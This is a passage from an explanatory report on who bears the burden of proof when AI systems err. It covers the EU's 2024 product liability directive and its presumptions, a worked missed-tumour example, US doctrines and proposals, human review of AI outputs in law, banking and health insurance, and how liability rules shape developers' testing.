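Someone also has to notice an error. Colorado's 2024 act required companies to report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it, so a company that had measured nothing would have had little to report. New York City avoids part of this problem by requiring an independent bias audit of hiring tools. Authorities with enough staff can look for errors themselves, but the budget for Colorado's new act is $46,190, on the assumption that the Department of Law will need two-fifths of a full-time post.

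## Liability after harm and the presumptions that help claimants

Someone harmed by an AI system usually has to sue for compensation and starts with the burden of proof. She must prove that she suffered damage, that the defendant was at fault or its product was defective, and that the fault or defect caused the damage. From 9 December 2026, a new European directive will require courts to presume some of these facts in her favour, and American scholars have proposed similar presumptions.

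### What a claimant has to prove

Fernández Llorca and colleagues distinguish three kinds of liability. Under fault-based liability, the claimant must identify the care that the defendant should have taken and prove that the defendant didn't take it. Under product liability, she must prove that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, even if the manufacturer was careful. Under strict liability, which many countries apply to dangerous activities, she only has to prove that the danger materialised and harmed her.

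To prove fault, a claimant needs records of how the developer built and tested the system. Even then, she may find that the developer tested carefully and the model still failed in a way nobody had predicted. A defect is no easier to prove, because no document lists the right output for every input and even a system without defects makes some mistakes.

Causation has two links, from the defect to the output and from the output to the harm. A patient's expert may discover that the training data contained few patients like her and still be unable to show that this gap produced her result. A doctor or an official usually acts on the output, so the developer can blame that person for the harm.

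### What the new directive changes

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. It covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Claimants do not have to prove fault, but they still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, which Articles 9 and 10 make easier.

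Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may attend a hearing, and can require the defendant to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. The defendant can also demand evidence from the claimant. The duty to disclose does not extend to companies outside the lawsuit, which remain subject to national rules.

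Article 10 lists the situations in which a court presumes a defect or a causal link:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The product is defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product is defective |
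| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for AI. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) names machine learning as a kind of complexity that can make proof excessively difficult. The claimant must argue that she faces such difficulties but need not prove them. She also need not explain how the AI system works or why it is hard to understand, since that would require the understanding she lacks.

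The claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is "likely", which the directive does not define. German civil courts ordinarily require certainty well above 51%, so a German claimant gains a good deal if "likely" means more likely than not. An Irish claimant would gain almost nothing, because the ordinary standard in Ireland is already the balance of probabilities.

### A missed tumour

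Suppose that in January 2027 a hospital in Munich buys a program that reads mammograms. The program marks a patient's scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and ten months later the patient learns that she has advanced breast cancer. She sues the developer.

She can prove the damage from her medical records. To get disclosure, she offers the old scan, the program's report and the opinion of another radiologist, who can see a tumour on the scan. This probably makes her claim plausible, although a radiologist who knows where the cancer later appeared will find the tumour more easily than one who doesn't. The court orders the developer to disclose its validation study, which shows that the program finds 90% of tumours in most women but only 70% in women who, like her, have dense breast tissue. The developer never told hospitals about this difference.

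A missed tumour is not an obvious malfunction, because sound programs also miss some. The directive's preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, and the nearest equivalent here would be a program that reported on the wrong patient's scan. The claimant might instead show that the developer broke medical device law, perhaps by testing the program on too few women with dense breast tissue. Missing logs could also trigger the presumption if the law required the program to keep them.

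If neither argument works, she can argue that proving a defect is excessively difficult and use the study to show that one is likely. In assessing whether a product is defective, the directive considers the needs of the people it is intended for and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a cancer detector is arguably similar. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe, so a line about dense tissue in the manual might not have protected the developer from liability.

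To prove causation, she has to link the program's weakness to her own missed tumour. The program misses 30 of every 100 tumours in dense tissue, but at its usual sensitivity it would miss 10. The weakness therefore accounts for 20 of the 30 misses, so the likelihood that it caused hers is 67%. If the program had found 85% of tumours in dense tissue, the likelihood would have been only 33%. But if the court accepts that the program is defective, it should presume the causal link, because late treatment is the typical result of a missed tumour.

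The developer can rebut each presumption. Its best evidence would be a study in which experienced radiologists also found only 70% of tumours in dense tissue, because a claimant would then struggle to argue that patients were entitled to expect more from the program. The developer could also show that the hospital used an unsupported scanner, or that earlier treatment would not have helped. In Germany, a party that wants to overturn a statutory presumption ordinarily has to prove the opposite, so the burden of persuasion moves to the developer. Under the American federal rule, the developer would only have to produce some evidence.

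The developer's liability to the patient would not shrink even if the radiologist also made a mistake. If the developer controlled the updates, it also could not escape liability by proving that the defect arose in a later one. In most EU countries it could still defend itself by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence would probably fail here, because the developer only had to count its results for dense tissue separately to find the defect.

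### Late laws and missing harms

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. A summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing the directive. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). As of 4 December, Austria's draft had not yet become a government bill.

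A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so a patient in a country that hasn't yet implemented it can't rely on Article 10 against a developer. The court must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient may have a claim against the state for implementing it late. National versions may also differ. Finland and Sweden word the "excessive difficulties" condition less strictly, and Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

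Programs already on sale stay under the old rules. But a substantial change, whether through an update or the system's own learning, can count as a new release, so retraining an old model may bring it under the new rules.

The larger gap is in the kinds of harm the directive covers. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use for work. The preamble excludes purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination, unless they come with a covered harm. A rejected job applicant, a borrower whose score was wrong and a customer whose bank froze her account therefore cannot claim under it for those losses alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. A European company that sells an agent under its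 own brand will be liable under the directive if the agent injures somebody, but not if it causes only financial loss.

A wrongful accusation of fraud can make someone ill, and a person with a medical diagnosis might then have a claim. If her bank built the fraud detector itself, the bank would count as the manufacturer, because the definition includes companies that develop products for their own use. She would still have to persuade a court that a wrong flag is a lack of safety, a description that fits a missed tumour much more naturally.

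Information is not a product under EU product liability law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. The developer of a chatbot that gave similar advice might argue that it had only supplied information. A claimant could reply that a chatbot is software, and its advice is what the software does when it runs. Courts will have to decide whether to treat the advice as information or as part of how the software works.

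### The directive that Europe dropped

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to help people who sue under national fault rules. Many of those rules cover financial loss or discrimination, so the proposal would have reached some of the harms that the product directive omits. It would have covered organisations that use AI as well as those that make it.

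Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system even before a lawsuit, if the person seeking it had first asked the company and made her claim plausible. If the company disobeyed a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The court would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's output if the claimant proved the fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output had led to her damage.

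Suppose a company sold a hiring program without testing it on older applicants, in breach of the AI Act. A rejected applicant of 58 would have had to prove the breach and that her score cost her the job, but not how the breach lowered her score. The developer could have avoided the presumption on that last point by showing that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. The proposal would therefore have relieved her of proving one causal link, but she would still have had to prove fault, which the product directive does not require.

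The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement among lawmakers. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In an October debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. However, the Act does not provide compensation for rejected applicants.

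Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents with AI agents have also raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a system is on sale. The product directive mostly leaves this open, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

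### Accidents that speak for themselves

Courts inferred fault from accidents long before computers existed. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court held that barrels do not fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless. Lawyers call this doctrine *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

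Under the American doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, a claimant normally has to show that the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and that she did not cause it herself. In most states, the jury may then infer negligence but does not have to, so the doctrine gets her case to the jury without moving the burden of persuasion. American product liability has a similar malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that sound products ordinarily don't.

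These doctrines suit AI systems that fail outrageously but are much weaker for ordinary errors. Suppose one mammogram program in five is defective, and defective programs miss 30% of tumours while sound ones miss 10%. After one missed tumour, the odds that the program is defective are 0.2 × 0.3 to 0.8 × 0.1, or 6 to 8. That is a probability of 43%, about double the initial 20% but still short of more likely than not. If the program had missed the tumours of two patients out of two, the probability would be 69%. A court that examines only one patient's accident would miss such a pattern, so other patients' records may matter more than any explanation of her case.

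Control is also harder to establish than it was for the warehouse, because the developer trained the model, the hospital chose the settings and the radiologist signed the report. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and California's Supreme Court let him call on all the staff who had treated him to explain it. Extending that idea to every company behind an AI system would give each of them a reason to produce evidence against the others, but could also draw in companies that had nothing to do with the error.

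Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that American courts should bring a malfunction doctrine into negligence law for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. It would also let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious wrongdoing by a person. A developer might then be liable for money a customer lost because its agent committed fraud, a loss the European directive does not cover. The developer of a model that wrongly scored a loan applicant probably would not be liable, because a poor forecast hardly resembles serious wrongdoing.

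### A presumption that the AI malfunctioned

Two American academics, Hiller and Sewell, proposed a broader rule in 2025. Courts would presume that an AI system had malfunctioned if it was advanced, opaque and used to make consequential decisions about people. To rebut the presumption, the developer or vendor would have to explain the decision. In a discrimination case, courts would then also presume that the system had a disparate impact, so an applicant would probably not need the statistics normally required at the first step of such a claim. The Office of Legal Counsel takes nearly the opposite view, that selection procedures are presumptively job-related.

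Hiller and Sewell build on Supreme Court decisions that use presumptions for reasons of probability, fairness and efficiency, and to settle facts that nobody can know. In one well-known example, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sold their shares after a company falsely denied that it was discussing a merger. Few could have proved that they had relied on the denial. The Court allowed a presumption that they had, because share prices generally reflect public statements and investors rely on those prices, but it let the company rebut the presumption.

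The comparison is strongest on fairness, since the company has the evidence in both situations, and weaker on probability. The *Basic* presumption reflects how markets usually work, whereas an opaque system that is right 95% of the time has usually not malfunctioned in a given case. Disputed decisions are wrong more often than decisions in general, which reduces this difference. But the proposed presumption would apply even when nothing about the decision looked odd, because it depends on the type of system rather than on the type of accident, as *res ipsa loquitur* does.

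Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues in an abstract published by The ALI Adviser in 2026 that harm caused by AI is not necessarily a malfunction, since properly warned consumers do not expect a product to be free of all risk. If the law treated every failure of a safety feature as a malfunction, developers would pay for each imperfection in the features they added, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax". European law is stricter, because warnings do not excuse a defect and a safety product's failure to prevent damage counts toward finding it defective.

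Kim and Eisler (2026) dispute that opacity makes algorithms harder to judge. They call human thinking the original black box, and argue that an algorithm is easier to test because it gives the same output for the same input. If so, a claimant needs access to the system more than she needs a presumption. Their description fits a scoring model better than a chatbot like Copilot, whose answers varied in *Weber*. The argument also assumes that the claimant will be allowed to test the system.

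The proposal's effect would depend heavily on what counts as a rebuttal. If a general validation study is enough, a company with a good study can rebut the presumption, and the claimant must again prove her case about a decision she can't explain. If the company must explain the individual decision, it may be unable to do so for a complex model, even one that performs well, and the presumption would then amount to strict liability for opaque AI.

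### A test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a way for American judges to decide when a litigant should get access to an AI system, which would deal with the "Catch-22" they describe. Their test has three parts:

1. The judge compares the evidence and resources that each side has. The request fails if the claimant could prove her case without more access, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.
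2. The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk to the company, and compares the result with the same ratio for a baseline. The baseline is the least access that would let her reproduce the elements of her claim. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high.
3. The company may offer a substitute, such as supervised testing, if it is equally useful for what she wants to prove and has no worse a ratio. It may even accept that the court will draw an unfavourable conclusion instead.

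Benefit here means what it would cost the claimant to obtain equivalent access herself, and risk means the company's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose an applicant alleges that a ranking system disfavours women. Her baseline might be permission to run test applications, the employer's instructions to the system and a sample of past applications. If this access is worth $300,000 to her and exposes the company to an expected loss of $30,000, the ratio of benefit to risk is 10. A request for the whole model, worth $2 million with an expected loss of $500,000, has a ratio of 4 and fails because that is below the baseline's. Anonymised logs, worth $100,000 with an expected loss of $5,000, have a ratio of 20 and pass.

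A request for the baseline always passes the second part, so a company could not defeat it by claiming a trade secret. Exaggerating risk would not help much either, because doubling every risk estimate would halve every ratio and leave the results unchanged. The company would have to exaggerate selectively, which a judge might notice. The definition of benefit is a weaker point, because a model that was expensive to train scores highly even if inspecting it would reveal little.

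The test draws on existing rules about relevance and proportionality, so judges could use it without new legislation. It could also help European judges decide what disclosure is "necessary and proportionate" under Article 9.

With the most opaque systems, the company itself may be unable to explain an output. The claimant may then be unable to prove her case even with everything the company has, and under the first part of the test the judge would refuse her request for access. Access helps when the company is withholding evidence, but when the evidence does not exist she needs a presumption. The European directive lets the court presume a defect if disclosure has failed to settle the matter and she can show that a defect is likely.

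## Who checks the output inside an organisation

Every organisation that uses AI decides, deliberately or not, whose job it is to catch a wrong output. By the time a patient sues over a tumour that a program missed, for example, someone at the hospital has already accepted the program's report. Courts hold the lawyer who signs a document responsible for everything in it. American banks have long had one team test the models another has built, and American health insurers generally need a clinician to make the decision to refuse care. Each arrangement depends on a person noticing the software's errors, which people in experiments often fail to do.

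### The lawyer who signs

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her case. In 2023, a Manhattan judge applied this rule to two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up, and sanctioned both because a fake opinion is not existing law (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

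Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. About two-thirds of the decisions are American, partly because American court records are easier to search.

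New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but some of the fall probably reflects a delay in counting. If those figures are grouped by decision date, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026, about 230 more than the database held in December 2025. Older cases are still being added, so the counts for recent quarters will grow too.

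Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, and judges usually let them off with a warning. Judges punish lawyers more severely. Most of the federal fines that the database lists for late April and early May 2026 were between $1,000 and $2,500, but Alabama's Supreme Court ordered one lawyer to pay $17,200 and referred the matter to the state bar. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a lawyer whom a judge removed from an insurance case and ordered to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both had used AI.

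Looking up a citation is quick, but checking that the case supports the argument means reading it, and lawyers are more tempted to skip that. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose brief contained invented quotations from real decisions. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court made him pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm.

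An organisation that buys a specialist tool still has a duty to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a test in which legal research products that search real documents before answering hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The test is old, but according to Charlotin's database, judges sanctioned lawyers in April 2026 who had used LexisNexis and CoCounsel.

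Judges rely on staff who use the same tools. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders containing serious errors. An intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and both judges later said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State* and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin attributes the invented cases in that matter to both the prosecutor and the judge. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award based on nonexistent authorities.

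Lawyers have good reason to check their opponents' citations, so a lawyer who signs a filing has a strong incentive to check their own first. Nobody has a similar incentive to check the citations in a scientific paper. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone referred to works that do not exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

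### The bank's validators

In 2011 American bank regulators advised banks to have their models validated, generally by people who had not built them and had no stake in the result. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank with a new fraud detector would go through roughly these steps:

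1. The builders define what the detector is for and test it on payments it has not seen, for example from a later period than the training data.
2. Validators examine the design, the data and the assumptions. If nobody can follow the model's reasoning, they can compare it with other models instead.
3. They compare the flags with what investigators later found, and ask for changes if the error rates fall outside the bank's limits.
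4. After launch, staff monitor the detector, since both customers and fraudsters change their habits.

The builders therefore carry the burden of persuasion, and the validators decide. Validation generally comes before first use, although the guidance allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model sooner if it limits the model or watches it more closely. The guidance calls the validators' work "effective challenge", which requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get things changed. A validator who reports to the head of the fraud team might lack the independence and the standing.

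The revision is looser than the guidance it replaced. The quality of a validation now depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

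The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. It covers a bank's statistical fraud detector but not a chatbot that summarises the fraud file for an investigator. It does not cover software that only follows fixed rules either, so it would not have applied to an accounting system like Horizon.

The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework that its examiners can use when reviewing generative and agentic AI. It suggests more human oversight and more independent validation where a failure would do more harm. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards. The OCC disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it.

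Bank guidance has another limit for customers who are wrongly flagged. It defines model risk as the chance of adverse financial consequences, and an afternoon the customer loses to a blocked payment costs the bank almost nothing. A detector that rarely misses fraud but often stops honest payments could therefore count as low-risk.

### The clinician who must decide

UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool compares an elderly patient with past patients and forecasts how long she will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that the subsidiary running it wanted patients' rehabilitation stays to be within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who strayed from the forecast risked losing their jobs. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. To meet the target, a team that gave one patient an extra week would have had to take those days from other patients.

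Families of patients sued the same month, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. They allege that the tool is wrong 90% of the time. That figure is the share of refusals reversed on appeal, so it covers few cases, since the complaint itself estimates that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth answers that doctors decide, using Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, leaving mainly the one for breach of contract. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the company has since had to hand over internal information. That matters because records of how often doctors departed from the forecast would be the best evidence of who was deciding.

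Federal rules already require a physician or another suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage refusal based on medical necessity. In 2024 the regulator added that an insurer cannot end care on an algorithm's prediction alone and must consider the individual patient. California has barred AI from making such refusals since January 2025. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires the medical director to use independent judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

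These laws specify who decides but not how carefully. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had checked the treatments against a list of approved diagnoses. Cigna disputed the report and called the software simple sorting technology. By ProPublica's account, a doctor still decided every claim, and a rule that only names the decision-maker can guarantee no more than that.

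### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Reviewers can add errors as well as remove them. If a system is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of those errors but also overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct outputs, she removes 200 errors and adds 190. At a 5% error rate, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one for the review to reduce the total number of errors.

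In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received correct advice throughout, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The scores cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with errors was presumably larger. The trial was small and involved no real patients.

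Experience only partly helps people catch an AI's errors. In a 2023 German study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues sometimes supplied a wrong category as the AI's suggestion. Very experienced readers chose the right category in about 82% of cases when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Beck and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept more AI errors when disagreeing takes more effort. They asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark the errors.

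The same thing can happen at work even if nobody is lazy. Suppose sending an output back for a second look costs a reviewer $20 in time and awkward questions, while letting a wrong one through costs her $100 on average, because managers rarely trace an error to her. She will send an output back only if she thinks it is at least 20% likely to be wrong. If each error costs the organisation and its customers $3,000, they would want her threshold to be below 1%. Outputs between the two thresholds go through, so the system is in effect presumed reliable, though nobody decided that it should be. A target like the one STAT described raises the cost of disagreeing further.

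A better AI system can make human checking worse. Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality for 44 résumés. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendation more often and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker AI.

### Where review and mixed teams help

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average the combination did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In tasks where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. So in the kinds of decisions these experiments tested, adding a person to a system that already outperforms them usually doesn't help.

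Everett and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors work through diagnostic cases. Doctors with conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw a language model's opinion before forming their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%. The model alone scored about 90%.

Software can also check people's work. At 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, a language model from OpenAI read the clinician's notes during the visit and raised an alert only when it found a likely problem. This design avoids asking a tired person to stay alert through hundreds of correct outputs. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run the study, so it had an interest in the result.

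The largest trial covered more than 100,000 women in Swedish breast screening. Software sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas, and radiologists read low-risk scans once and high-risk scans twice. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read the scans without AI, and did 44% less reading. The radiologists still made the decisions, and they focused on the scans where a mistake was most likely.

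An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many they catch. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. Without such a count, a manager who says that a human checks every output has not shown that the reviewers catch errors.

### What supplier contracts leave the buyer to prove

Many organisations buy their AI, so they also have to agree with the supplier on who is responsible for it. Under the new bank guidance, a bank has to understand and monitor a purchased model even if the supplier withholds the code. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that outsourcing a model does not transfer its risk to the supplier.

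A warranty is a promise that lets the buyer claim compensation if the promise proves false. Software suppliers often warrant only that the product will work substantially as its documentation describes. If the documentation contains no error rate, the supplier may not be in breach even when its fraud detector flags half of a bank's honest customers. A useful warranty contains numbers, such as at least 95% sensitivity and at most 5% false positives on the bank's own payments.

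Under the American commercial code for sales of goods, the seller generally has to show that a product conforms to the contract until the buyer accepts it, after which the buyer must prove that it is defective. A bank that tests the detector on its own data before accepting it therefore keeps the burden on the supplier during the test. Courts often apply the code to software, but less readily to cloud services.

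Even if an organisation proves that its supplier breached the contract, it may recover little money. The contract analysts TermScout found in 2025 that 88% of AI suppliers capped their own liability, and a common cap is the previous year's fees. If the detector costs $200,000 a year and wrongly flags 500 customers, who lose $3,000 each, the harm is $1.5 million, but under that cap the supplier pays at most $200,000. Insurance may not cover the rest. American Banker cites a report that lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps.

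Some suppliers' terms make customers responsible for checking outputs. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users required them to evaluate outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. The terms also barred them from using an output about a person for decisions on matters such as credit, jobs or medical care. If an employee pastes a loan application into a personal account, the bank may therefore be unable to hold the supplier responsible.

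Access to evidence is often more useful to the buyer than a warranty. A contract can give the bank the supplier's validation results for each customer group, the logs, and notice before a new version goes live, but it also has to let the bank disclose the evidence. If the validation results are confidential, the bank may know that its detector is sound and still be unable to prove it to a court or to the customer whose account it closed.

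## What each rule leads developers to do

A bank can get validation results from a product's developer only if the developer has tested the product. Testing costs the developer money, but depending on who has to prove what, it may bring in sales the developer could not otherwise make or help it avoid fines and damages. Economists have measured how makers of medical devices respond to such incentives, and a New York City law on hiring software has produced some direct evidence about AI.

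### One program under four rules

Let T be the cost of a test, q the probability that the program has a serious fault, and R the cost of repairing it. Testing costs T + q × R on average, because a developer that finds a fault also has to repair it. Let L be what the developer expects to lose if it does not test. It tests if:

T + q × R < L

Suppose a company has written a program that sorts patients' messages to their doctors by urgency, and expects to earn $2 million from it. There is a 30% chance that the program has a fault, which would do patients $3 million of harm. A test costs $300,000 and always finds the fault, and a repair costs $200,000. Testing and any repair therefore cost $360,000 on average and prevent $900,000 of harm, so they are worthwhile for society.

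The company's choice depends on L. Suppose patients recover compensation for only 5% of the harm if the law presumes that the program is reliable, and for half of it if courts presume a defect or a causal link in the patients' favour. Under a self-assessment law, suppose patients still recover 5%, a compliance file costs $40,000, and a company without one has a 10% chance of a $1 million fine.

| Rule | Expected profit without a test | Expected profit with a test | What the company does |
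|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed reliable | $1,955,000 | $1,640,000 | Sells untested |
| Proof before sale | $0 | $1,640,000 | Tests |
| Self-assessment | $1,915,000, with a file | $1,600,000, with a file | Writes the file and sells untested |
| Liability with presumptions | $1,550,000 | $1,640,000 | Tests |

Under the presumption of reliability, the company would still test if buyers were willing to pay at least $315,000 more for a tested program. Hospitals might pay that, but a buyer who cannot tell a good test from a bad one has little reason to. Under the liability rule, the company tests only if it expects to pay for more than 40% of the harm, so a modest change in how courts apply the presumptions could reverse its decision.

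The self-assessment result depends on what the law requires the file to contain. A safe harbour like the presumption in Colorado's 2024 act gives a company the same protection for a $40,000 file as for a $300,000 test. If the law instead required a measured error rate, a file without a test would not count, and the company would have to either test or break the law. Breaking the law would still be more profitable, at $1,855,000. The chance of the fine would have to exceed about 36% for testing to be more profitable.

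### Preferring not to know

Under the presumption of reliability, the company would not want the test even if it were free, because it would spend $60,000 on repairs on average to avoid $45,000 in claims. If it found a fault and didn't repair it, its own test report would be claimants' best evidence. If the report let patients recover half of their losses, ignoring a known fault would cost the company $1.5 million.

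Disclosure rules can strengthen the incentive not to test, because they apply only to evidence that exists. The European product liability directive penalises a company that withholds evidence, but a company that never tested has no test results to withhold. To remove this incentive, a court would have to treat a missing test at least as severely as one with bad results. The directive does this only indirectly, when a mandatory safety rule required the test.

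### Who can afford the proof

Requiring proof before sale makes the company test, but it can also keep a program off the market. A smaller developer that expected to earn $300,000 from the same program would lose $60,000 by testing, so it would abandon the program despite a 70% chance that nothing is wrong with it. A developer expecting $400,000 would go ahead, but testing would take 90% of its profit, compared with 18% for the company that expects $2 million.

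Liability can fail to deter small developers from selling bad products, because they may be unable to pay the full damages. A company with only $500,000, for example, cannot pay $1.5 million. Its expected loss from selling an untested product is 0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000, which is less than the cost of testing, so it sells without testing. Proof before sale has a different weakness, since it can exclude small developers that have good products.

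### Being first to prove a new device

Developers of a new type of device also have to find out what the regulator will accept as proof. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Harvard Business School economist Ariel Dora Stern measured the resulting delay for high-risk devices that went through the FDA's approval process between 1977 and 2007. The first device of a new type spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in the process than the next one. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

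Much of the delay came from not knowing what the FDA wanted, and little of it from the novelty of the technology. Approval times for later devices fell by about 40% once it was clear what an application should contain. Small companies seem to avoid going first. Fierce Biotech reports that private companies with revenues under $500 million made 14% of the follow-on devices in Stern's data but only 7% of the first ones. That may be because small firms struggle to pay for the delay, though they may also have fewer new types of device to offer.

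Stern's data end before the FDA had authorised more than a few AI devices, and nearly all AI devices now use the quicker clearance route. But the same problem probably affects anyone who has to prove that a new kind of AI system works. One developer pays to settle what counts as proof, and its competitors benefit. A delay of 7.2 months also matters more for software. A developer that updates its model every month would be seven versions ahead by the time the regulator approved the submitted version, unless the regulator had agreed in advance to a plan for changes.

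### What happened when the FDA asked for less

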